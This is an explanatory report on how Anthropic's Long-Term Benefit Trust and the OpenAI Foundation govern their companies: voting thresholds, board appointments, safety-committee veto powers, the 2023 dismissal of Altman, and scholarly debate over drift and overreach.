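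How the employees would vote is hard to predict. They know more than the trustees about how Anthropic handles safety, and some may have joined because of its stated mission. But they depend on its executives for their jobs, and many own its stock, so they don't meet the independence test Anthropic set for its trustees. TechCrunch compared the rule with events at OpenAI in 2023, when staff loyalty to Sam Altman helped reverse his dismissal as chief executive. Anthropic appears to have made that kind of staff power a formal part of its structure. Unlike a threat of mass resignation, a vote at least has a known procedure and a definite result.

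### When the founders leave

The Class T share has no expiry date, but Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears if the number of founders in the Founder LLC stays below three for 90 days. Five of the seven founders would have to leave for that to happen. According to 凤凰网, the founders can also choose to end their special control ten years after the listing.

Until then, fewer people may come to control the same 50.1%. Popular AI describes the rule as requiring a majority of the *continuing* founders to agree on how to vote the share. That means four people while all seven remain but only two if three remain, and those two could be Dario and Daniela Amodei. If the 85% threshold counts all general votes, two people could then protect the trust even if everybody else voted against it.

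Once the Class F share no longer exists, the Class A holders take over the general vote and elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. KSL reports that the board will then also divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Companies once commonly used staggered boards like this against hostile takeovers. Large US companies have mostly switched to electing all their directors annually in this century, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders.

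Suppose that one of the three shareholder-elected seats comes up for election each year. An investor who bought 60% of the Class A shares could fill one seat at the first annual meeting, a second a year later and the third a year after that. The investor still wouldn't control the board as long as the trust elects the other four directors. The staggered terms would matter far more if the trust no longer existed, because the investor could eventually fill every seat. The delay would give the sitting directors at least another year to find a different buyer or persuade shareholders to change their minds.

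Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. It would certainly have fewer rivals. But if the threshold counts all general votes, the founders' departure would also remove the trust's best protection against abolition, because they could no longer block abolition with a single share. Abolishing the trust would then take 85% of the Class A votes, which is still a very high bar.

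### The argument that the trust is powerless

AI Lab Watch, a blog about the conduct of AI companies, argued during the trust's phase-in that the trust might have no real power over shareholders. Anthropic had acknowledged that "sufficiently large supermajorities" could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it had not said how large. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough of the company to reach the threshold easily. This power could matter even if it was never used, because trustees who expected to lose their positions might avoid upsetting those investors.

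The blogger also treated Anthropic's silence as evidence, finding it hard to imagine how publishing a percentage would hurt the company unless the percentage was embarrassing. In the comments, one reader went further and argued that outsiders should assume governance structures are mediocre until a company gives them good evidence otherwise. Another asked whether such structures are ineffective by design or in practice, because critics who find a design sound could still be disappointed by what people do with it.

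The 2026 filings show that Amazon's and Google's Class N shares carry no general votes, so the two companies cannot form a supermajority on their own however much of Anthropic they own. The filings also confirmed that the trust has the right to elect four of the seven directors, and three of those four seats were already filled at the time. A threshold of 85% is not embarrassingly low. But if Longterm Wiki is right that it took effect only a year after the last stage of the phase-in, the threshold was lower when AI Lab Watch raised its concern, which was more reasonable then than it looks now.

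The deterrence argument has held up better, although it now applies to different people. Trustees have little reason to fear investors acting without the founders, at least if the Class F share counts toward the 85%. A trustee thinking of removing Dario Amodei, however, has to consider that the founders might join investors against the trust, or join employees in opposing its choice for the designated seat.

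The blog AI Lab Watch accepted that other groups perhaps should have power over the trust, in case the trust collapsed or did something illegitimate, or simply to satisfy investors. But it complained that outsiders couldn't judge whether Anthropic had set a sensible threshold for overriding the trust. A simple majority would have let investors overrule the trust that was meant to resist them, while a requirement of unanimity would have made bad trustees almost impossible to remove. The 85% threshold, which counts the founders' votes, gives investors some protection against terrible trustees, but only if the founders share their judgment of the trustees.

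The founders were involved in choosing the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in Stokel-Walker's article that this could help to preserve the mission but could also cast doubt on the trustees' independence. If trustees share the founders' outlook, the founders may never need to overrule them, and this problem would not be visible in the voting thresholds. Neil Shah, one of the five trustees whom Anthropic's board chose at the start, still chairs the trust, and the trustees who joined later were chosen by that first group or its successors.

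## How does OpenAI's nonprofit control its company?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs OpenAI's business. A Foundation committee can also halt the release of a model. When this structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26% of the company. On paper, the Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust. But most members of its board also sit on the company's board, so they are largely overseeing themselves.

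### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation*, which its founders filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015, created a corporation without stock, so investors could not buy shares and use the votes to replace the board. But OpenAI also had no shares to offer in return for money or work. According to Wikipedia, it spent $7 million on its first 52 employees in 2016, paid its researchers less than Facebook or Google did, and gave them no stock options.

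In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to fund its growth and capped what investors could earn from it. The first outside investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and any return above that belonged to the nonprofit. For example, if a $10 million investment would otherwise have earned $1.5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $500 million.

The nonprofit managed this subsidiary directly. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

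In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit hired its own staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Press reports valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, but it would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder.

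Opponents appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign by legal advocates and former OpenAI employees, argued in April 2025 that the charity's mission had always been to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, not to build it, and that the nonprofit could not pursue this mission properly without controlling the company. That month, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent California's attorney general a separate petition, which OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) dismissed as resting on serious misconceptions.

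By then OpenAI had already conceded the main point, announcing on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, though the company would also remove the profit caps. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect itself from a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit for this purpose. These explanations could both be true, since voting rights that protect a charity's mission also protect the sitting board from a bidder.

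OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The table, based on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows the new structure alongside the previous one and OpenAI's original proposal.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business directly | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and has approval rights on safety |
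| Mission against profit | Mission came first | At best, directors would balance the two | Mission alone counts on safety and security; directors balance elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |

Not For Private Gain considers the result much better than the 2024 plan and clearly worse than the old structure. That seems right about control, but the financial comparison is harder. At a valuation of $500 billion, 26% is worth $130 billion and 2% is worth $10 billion, so the nonprofit gained a great deal. But if OpenAI one day earned its investors far more than the caps allowed, the old terms would have given the nonprofit all of the excess, while its current stake gives it only about a quarter. OpenAI never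 published the details of the caps that applied just before the conversion, so outsiders can't calculate how high returns would have to be for the new terms to leave the nonprofit worse off.

### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, the Class N common stock. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the conversion, gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds that stock. It also gives the board "the power and authority" to remove directors, but without the word "sole", and the company's charter lets ordinary shareholders remove them too.

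Not For Private Gain describes the charter's rules for removing and replacing directors. The Foundation's board can remove a director by its own vote. Shareholders can also remove one with a two-thirds majority, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. The Foundation then chooses the replacements.

Shareholders would find it hard to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. Assuming one vote per share, the Foundation began with 26% of the votes and everyone else with 74%, so a two-thirds majority would need about 90% of the other shares (66.7 / 74). Microsoft held roughly 27%, and the remaining investors and employees, with 47%, could not reach two-thirds without it. Even a successful vote would not give investors a director of their own. The power to remove directors might still make them more cautious about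 annoying investors, which is why Not For Private Gain objects to shareholders having it at all.

Changes that need the Foundation's written approval include altering the company's stated mission, selling the company or a material part of its assets, issuing more Class N stock, and amending the charter in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder. The company also needs the Foundation's approval to create most kinds of new stock that vote in director elections. Investors therefore cannot end the Foundation's control, even if they all agree, but the Foundation's board can, because the California agreement lets it decide whether to give up the Class N stock.

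Before the conversion, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it did in November 2023. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* reports testimony by David Schizer, a law professor at Columbia, that dismissing him now takes two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Under that rule, he could keep the job without majority support. Schizer calculated in spring 2026 that Altman needed only two allies on the board, but with six non-employee directors, as there were then, the rule as reported would seem to require three.

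The Foundation may be able to get around this minority by replacing the directors in it. Suppose the company's board has nine directors, eight of them non-employees. Five of the eight want to dismiss Altman and three don't, so the motion fails because it needs six votes. Now suppose that all nine also sit on the Foundation's board, along with two people who are not company directors. If those two side with the five, they have a seven-to-four majority on the Foundation's board and could replace the three opponents with people who would vote for dismissal. This assumes that the Foundation's board needs only an ordinary majority to remove a company director. Directors would also have to remove their own colleagues, which they are usually reluctant to do.

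### The Foundation's money

OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation's stake as 26%, worth about $130 billion, but only as of the closing in October 2025. Stokel-Walker's article repeated the percentage in November 2026. The stake would have fallen if OpenAI had issued new shares after the closing without giving the Foundation a proportional number. For example, if OpenAI issued one new share for every ten existing shares and the Foundation received none, its stake would fall from 26% to 23.6%.

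Later valuations don't show whether this has happened, because a stake can rise in value while it shrinks as a percentage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that this sum made it the largest charity in the US. By September 2026, the equity stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The 26% figure is therefore best treated as the Foundation's starting share, not its current one.

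Dilution would not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, which depends on the Class N stock, but it would make it a little easier for shareholders to vote to remove them. If the Foundation's stake fell to 20%, it would be outvoted if about 83% of the other shares supported removal, compared with 90% at the start.

The rights to shares presumably refer to the Foundation's warrant, a contract that entitles it to receive more shares later. The Foundation receives these shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it receives more of them the further the price is above that level. If the number of shares stays the same, a tenfold rise would take OpenAI's value from $500 billion to about $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would receive.

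*Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public would benefit from caution, which could influence decisions about releasing models. The warrant's long horizon weakens this argument somewhat. According to OpenAI, how much the Foundation receives depends on the share price when the warrant expires, so rushing out a model in 2027 helps only if the gain lasts until about 2040, and a disaster before then could wipe it out. The Foundation's 26% stake gives it a more immediate reason to care about revenue.

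### What the attorneys general required

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of the conversion in October 2024 and hired the financial advisers Moelis & Company to examine it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, conducted his own review. Each agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted about twenty conditions, most of which are the same in both states.

The most important condition suspends the usual balancing duty of a PBC's directors on safety and security issues. On those issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" or anything else. The Foundation is a stockholder, so the rule excludes its returns too. Under the charter, a director could not support releasing a risky model on the grounds that the proceeds would pay for medical research.

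The rule still leaves a lot of room for argument, because the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is not the same as minimising risk. A director could sincerely believe that a quick release serves the mission by keeping OpenAI ahead of a less careful competitor. The rule excludes profit as a reason, but directors can still conclude that the profitable choice also serves the mission.

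It also covers only safety and security. *Not For Private Gain* criticizes the omission of lobbying, where commercial interests could also conflict with the mission. OpenAI has not explained publicly how it decides whether something counts as a safety or security issue. If the company considered a military contract, for instance, the directors' duties might depend on whether someone had labeled the decision a safety or security issue.

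Other conditions deal with information and resources:

- The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.
- California can hire experts to review these transactions, at the Foundation's expense.
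- Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet California's lawyers twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter.
- The company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law would not otherwise require.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

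The California agreement ends only if both the attorney general and OpenAI consent in writing, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears any disputes about it. But several of its protections apply only while the Foundation holds the Class N stock. If the Foundation's board decided to give up that stock, the agreement would give California 21 days to examine the change of control, but no explicit veto. The attorney general would have to find grounds to challenge the decision in court.

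Outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI has kept to these terms. Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the conversion, assessed twenty of them in September 2026 and rated OpenAI simply "compliant" on five. It could only presume compliance on eight more. It rated three as potentially breached: the mission's priority on safety issues, the resources for the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. Many of the gaps in the assessment exist because OpenAI has not published the relevant contracts and records.

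### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models and can require changes to safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even when a model meets the company's safety thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.

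The company makes most release decisions internally. Stokel-Walker describes the usual process under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, then Altman or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene, but someone has to make sure it learns enough about the model in time.

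In the earlier example of a model that might help attackers break into power stations, the committee could halt the release without persuading or replacing the company's directors. A committee with a clear contractual right to do so could act the same day, whereas Anthropic's trustees can only change the board.

Outsiders can't tell how clear the right is, because neither the September 2024 document that set out the committee's powers nor the contract with the company is public. OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the conversion. The framework doesn't reflect the committee's authority to stop a release or the existence of two separate boards. An employee who relied on it alone would not learn that the Foundation can overrule the chief executive on safety.

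The committee is also made up of part-time board members, while the company has thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking. As of September 2026, the Foundation still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that year that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body whose committee can veto the company on safety, and it suggests that OpenAI's leaders think of the Foundation mainly as a charity that gives money away.

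Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further when the conversion closed, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That claim is now too strong, since Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, has testified that the committee twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. But those requests concerned only the area where the Foundation has its strongest rights, and Weissman was criticizing its control of the whole business.

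### Two boards with mostly the same people

When the conversion closed, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman. Seven of them, all but Kolter, also became the directors of OpenAI Group. Two more people, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026, and Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's in September. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards.

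OpenAI says it gave the two boards overlapping members "to avoid fragmented governance". One advantage is that most of the Foundation's directors, unlike Anthropic's trustees, attend the company's board meetings and see its plans. When they help approve a budget, for example, they know which safety projects it leaves out.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, which is a problem when the Foundation has to judge that board. For example, if OpenAI Group's directors approved an aggressive release schedule and the Foundation had to decide whether to replace some of them for neglecting the mission, those nine would be judging a decision they took part in. As company directors they normally consider shareholders' returns alongside the mission, but as Foundation directors they owe their duties to the mission and the public. The California agreement requires them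 to attend annual training on the difference, which the company's chief compliance officer helps to provide.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax and nonprofit law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. But she thinks that for directors who sit on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

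Not For Private Gain argues that the Class N stock would do little for the public if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal to the company first. The stock's legal power would be unchanged, but it would mainly entrench the directors it was meant to discipline, by protecting them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

The company's board also decides which of its members count as independent. Altman is the only member who works for the company, so by a narrow definition the board easily has the required independent majority. But Vélez and Vince, though they may be excellent directors, have a business relationship with the company they oversee. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers, prominent enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

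As chair of the Safety and Security Committee, however, Kolter cannot be a director of the company. Kolter instead attends the company's board and committee meetings as a non-voting observer and receives the same information as its directors. The chair therefore knows much of what the company's directors know but has no duty to weigh shareholders' returns.

The attorneys general required a second director of this kind within a year, and Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline. California's text calls for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025. Delaware's requires only that the board have two such directors, including the committee's chair, and Christiano clearly satisfies that. Not For Private Gain had urged OpenAI to recruit a new person with relevant expertise.

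Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee to help reduce this risk, and wrote that the appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

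Christiano remained outspoken after joining. In a lecture two months later, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes Christiano on AI laboratories' work on algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now". An overseer anxious to please the company would be unlikely to say this in public. But Christiano has only one of eleven votes at the Foundation and none at the company. Such a director can have the most influence through the committee, because it can act on safety without first persuading the company's board.

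### Musk's lawsuit and a possible listing

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued Altman and OpenAI in federal court in California in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the charitable purpose that Musk's donations had supported. The case went to trial in spring 2026 but has not undone the conversion. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation still held its Class N stock and its power over the board, and that the company's charter had not changed since October 2025.

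The trial did make the structure easier to understand, because it brought out information that OpenAI had mostly not volunteered. Kolter's account of the committee's requests, Taylor's description of the nonprofit and Schizer's analysis of the rule protecting the chief executive all come from testimony.

OpenAI Group is still private, but Not For Private Gain cites reports that it plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the agreement with California, but it could involve a new charter and new classes of shares, as Anthropic's did. Some of those changes would need the Foundation's written approval, and most of the people giving it would also be the company directors who had proposed the listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive.

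### The Foundation and Anthropic's trust compared

| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it appoints | All | Four of seven, with a possible employee vote on one |
| Economic stake | 26% at the conversion, plus a warrant | None |
| Overlap with the company's board | Nine of eleven Foundation directors, if nobody has left | Trustees are separate from the directors they elect |
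| Direct power over a release | Its committee can halt one | None |
| Who can end its control | The Foundation's own board, after notice to California | Reportedly 85% of shareholders, or the trustees with the board's approval |

The Foundation's advantage over Anthropic's trust in appointing directors is larger than the difference between seven seats and four. The trust can lose a board vote if one of its four directors defects. No other group elects directors at OpenAI, so if the Foundation's board were united against a plan, it could replace every director who supported it.

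The Foundation's economic stake, however, gives it a reason to avoid safety delays. Suppose a delay would reduce the value of OpenAI Group by 2%, from $500 billion to $490 billion. With a 26% stake, the Foundation would lose $2.6 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. Anthropic's trust would lose nothing from a similar delay at Anthropic. The Foundation's directors don't personally profit from its stake, so the temptation is weaker than if they owned shares themselves. But it may be harder to notice, because people who would be ashamed to endanger the public for their own profit might take the same risk to fund medical research.

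Shared directors make that temptation worse, because the people who would have to accept the loss on the Foundation's behalf have usually helped set the company's targets. Anthropic's trustees avoid this by staying off the board, but they know less about what happens there as a result. Kolter and Christiano come closest to combining the advantages of both arrangements, since they can see what the company's directors see without owing anything to its shareholders. But they are two of eleven, and the other nine could outvote them on whether to keep the Class N stock.

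## Have the overseers used their powers, and what happened?

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, and most of the directors behind the dismissal soon left. Overseers have acted more quietly since then. A committee of the nonprofit has twice asked OpenAI to delay a model. Anthropic's trust has elected directors and left seats empty, and one of its trustees left to join the company's management, but the trust isn't known to have removed a director or publicly opposed one of the company's decisions. The evidence is limited, and most of it can be interpreted in more than one way.

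### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board announced on 17 November 2023 that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors could legally dismiss him by simple majority, and as directors of a charity they did not have to consider what the dismissal would cost investors.

The staff objected almost at once. According to Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, which owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion to it, promised all of them jobs. This made the threat much more credible, because the signers no longer had to worry about finding work.

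OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the company paid them partly in shares, which they had few chances to sell. After Altman's dismissal in November 2023, outside investors began pulling out of planned purchases of staff shares and considered revaluing the company's equity at zero, so employees had reason to fear getting nothing for their shares. In February 2024, with Altman back in charge, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital bought staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $290,000 at the old price would have sold for about $800,000.

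Microsoft had another kind of leverage because OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's servers. Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to them would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but it was central to the negotiations over Altman's return.

The board therefore had the power to dismiss the chief executive, but the dismissal failed even though no court or shareholder vote reversed it. The directors couldn't make anyone work for the chief executive they chose. If they had insisted on their decision, they might have ended up governing a company with about 70 employees and an unreliable supply of computing power.

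Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. This finding should be treated with some caution, because OpenAI announced it while also announcing that Altman would continue to lead the company. According to Altiorem's summary, the board acted over safety concerns. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a board that can't rely on what the chief executive tells it will struggle to oversee safety. One former director said the goal "was to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". But if the review is right, the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous model.

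This limits what anyone can learn from the episode. It is good evidence that a board needs its staff and suppliers to go along with a decision as big as replacing the chief executive, but much weaker evidence about what staff would do if a board delayed a risky model and explained the danger. OpenAI's employees heard a vague charge about Altman's candour, and many presumably thought the board was making a mistake. Others may have signed for the money, out of loyalty to Altman, or because everyone around them was signing.

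### The argument that money and talent win

According to Board Agenda (2023), the law scholar Roberto Tallarita argued in Harvard Business Review the following month that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives", and that even a creative governance structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. Board Agenda also quotes Tallarita as writing that someone could perhaps design a "waterproof solution", but that no corporate planner had yet done so.

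Tallarita's name for the problem, "amoral drift", comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for a different mechanism. Suppose a company could make more money by polluting a river, and a bidder who plans to do so offers its shareholders a high price. Many of them would prefer a clean river, but each owns too few shares to affect the outcome and so has little reason to refuse the money. The directors expect this, so they start polluting first to keep the share price up and avoid a takeover.

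That can't be what happened at OpenAI, because nobody could take over the nonprofit by buying its shares. The Harvard Law Review chapter has an explanation that fits better. It attributes the outcome to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a share of the future profits and also provide something the company can't do without. Unhappy investors can only sell or complain, but engineers can leave together and a supplier of computing power can stop supplying it.

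Employees and suppliers are normally more cautious than shareholders, because they lose their jobs or go unpaid if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. Paying employees in shares gives them more to gain. Suppose a hasty product launch is equally likely to triple a company's value or destroy it. An employee who earns only a salary has nothing to gain from the launch, but one who also owns $1 million of shares would end up with either $3 million or nothing, an average of $1.5 million. The risk of losing a job would normally make that gamble less attractive, but AI developers can easily find another one.

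The incentives are real, but the chapter's account of how they worked at OpenAI is openly speculative and rests mostly on one week in 2023. Its suggested remedies would also be hard to apply. A company could give its staff more shares when it meets safety goals and fewer after accidents. Somebody would have to measure safety, and the chapter suggests an outside referee like Anthropic's trust. But such share awards typically depend on results over three years, while some dangers could take much longer to appear, and few people would accept a job if they had to wait a decade for their pay.

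Paying everyone in cash would avoid the problem, but young companies usually can't afford it. Anthropic is no longer so short of cash. Mowshowitz puts its holdings at $131 billion in October 2026, but it also has enormous computing bills. A competitor offering shares that might triple in value could still hire away its best researchers.

### The argument that overseers do too much

Critics had mostly worried that the overseers would be too weak, but Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think they may also overreach, and harm both the investors and the mission. Their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as raising billions from investors who want a profit and then letting "self-appointed" people decide how much of it to sacrifice.

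Fried and Reiter's example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and largely choose its own members. The two sides kept their disagreements mostly private for about twenty years. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) reports that the decision led to lawsuits and divestment by several US state pension funds and, according to Fried and Reiter, contributed to billions of dollars in lost market value at Unilever. In 2022, Unilever permanently transferred the rights needed to run the Israeli business to its local licensee, so the sales continued against the board's wishes.

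Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board put the company at risk by dismissing Altman. Most of its members then lost their seats, and several prominent safety researchers later left. People who wanted a more cautious OpenAI ended up with less influence.

Fried and Reiter's reading is the strongest reply to the drift argument because it explains the same events without assuming that the board was right. Tallarita's reasoning suggests that profit-seeking parties defeated the overseers. On Fried and Reiter's reading, the overseers made a reckless decision, and the people it would have harmed stopped it from taking effect. The review's finding that safety was not the reason for the dismissal somewhat supports their reading. But the researchers might have left anyway, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if the board had never acted.

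Their evidence is also thin. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, counts only three companies that have ever given mission guardians power over investors in a for-profit business: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. That count evidently excludes foundation-owned companies such as Novo Nordisk, which have existed for much longer, so two crises in three companies is less alarming than it sounds. The Ben & Jerry's board also oversaw a single brand inside a conglomerate it didn't control, which made conflict unusually likely.

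Both arguments can be true, since a board can misjudge a situation, or judge it correctly and still lose to its staff and suppliers. But they lead to different advice. Someone worried about drift would want to protect the overseers from more people, including employees, while someone worried about overreach would want to make them easier to remove. Fried and Reiter therefore prefer Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's in one respect, which is that shareholders can override the trust. They call this power a "kill switch" and accept that it may make the overseers less effective on safety.

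### Could the same thing happen at Anthropic?

Anthropic has the same kinds of superstakeholders as OpenAI did. It pays its staff partly in shares, and two of its largest shareholders, Amazon and Google, also supply it with computing power. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes in board elections, but Microsoft was able to put pressure on OpenAI's board in 2023 without any.

The company's leaders seem aware of the danger. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported in August that interviewers were asking job candidates how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One person admitted answering that they would not be happy. The question may put off people interested only in money, but most candidates can guess which answer the company wants. Even someone who gives that answer sincerely may feel differently after several years, with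 a mortgage and a large holding of Anthropic stock.

At the offering price of $83, an employee with 10,000 shares owned $830,000 of stock. If the trust's four directors held back an important model and the share price fell by a fifth, the employee would lose $166,000, which is a strong reason to want different directors. When *Fortune* wrote about the listing, more than 2,500 employees expected to benefit from it.

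The listing could reduce or increase this pressure. Employees of a listed company don't depend on a single negotiated share sale, as OpenAI's did, and those who have sold most of their shares have less reason to revolt. But investors can reprice the stock within minutes of a safety decision, and everyone at the company can see the change. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's registration statement downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That might be an early sign of drift, or just how companies talk to prospective shareholders.

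Fried and Reiter's theory is harder to test at Anthropic, because the trust has not visibly overruled anyone. Their kill switch, an 85% shareholder vote, would also take a long time to organise, while OpenAI's employees forced their board to back down within days. If Anthropic's trustees overreached, the staff would probably stop them long before the shareholders could, but the staff could also stop trustees who were right.

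Anthropic's trustees can still learn from OpenAI's mistakes. Directors who wanted to delay a model could explain the specific danger to employees and discuss the decision with the company's main suppliers beforehand. These steps wouldn't guarantee support, but they would give people who care about the mission a reason to stay.

### The directors the trust has elected

Anthropic's trust has used its main power several times. The table gives only the periods that public statements confirm, so Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan may have joined well before the dates shown.

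| Director | Background | Known period in office |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Technology executive | About May 2024 to May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | By January 2026, and still in office in October 2026 |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | In office in October 2026 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | In office in October 2026 |

The appointments show that the trustees do choose directors and have favoured people who have run large organisations. Hastings is also the board's lead independent director, according to KSL. The appointments don't show whether the trustees and Anthropic's management ever disagreed about a candidate, because the announcement would look the same whether the trustees insisted on a director or the chief executive suggested one.

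Kreps resigned in May 2026 after two years, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. The trust had still not filled the seat in late October, more than five months later, and by then Anthropic had filed to sell its shares to the public. Finding a qualified person without conflicts takes time, especially just before a listing. But the trustees had only four seats to fill, and their directors had no majority without this one.

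There may have been an earlier gap too. The Harvard Law Review chapter found that, under the charter then in force, the trust would be able to elect three of five directors eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Anthropic appears to have passed that mark in the first half of 2024, so the trust should have been able to elect a majority by early 2025. But when Anthropic (2026) quoted the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, on the trustees' achievements in January 2026, he named only Kreps and Hastings as directors they had appointed. His list may have been incomplete. If it was complete, either the trust left a third seat unused for around a year or Anthropic had changed the timetable.

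The trust has few powers, and an empty seat weakens it further without anyone having to overrule the trustees. That would suit any investors who wanted a weaker trust. But the vacancy is not evidence of drift, because it could have an innocent cause, such as a difficult search or slowness, rather than pressure from management.

### Turnover among the trustees

At least nine people have served as trustees since 2023, although the trust has only five seats. Shah is the only one of the original five trustees who remains.

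| Trustee | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | 2023 | Still chair in October 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | By early 2025 |
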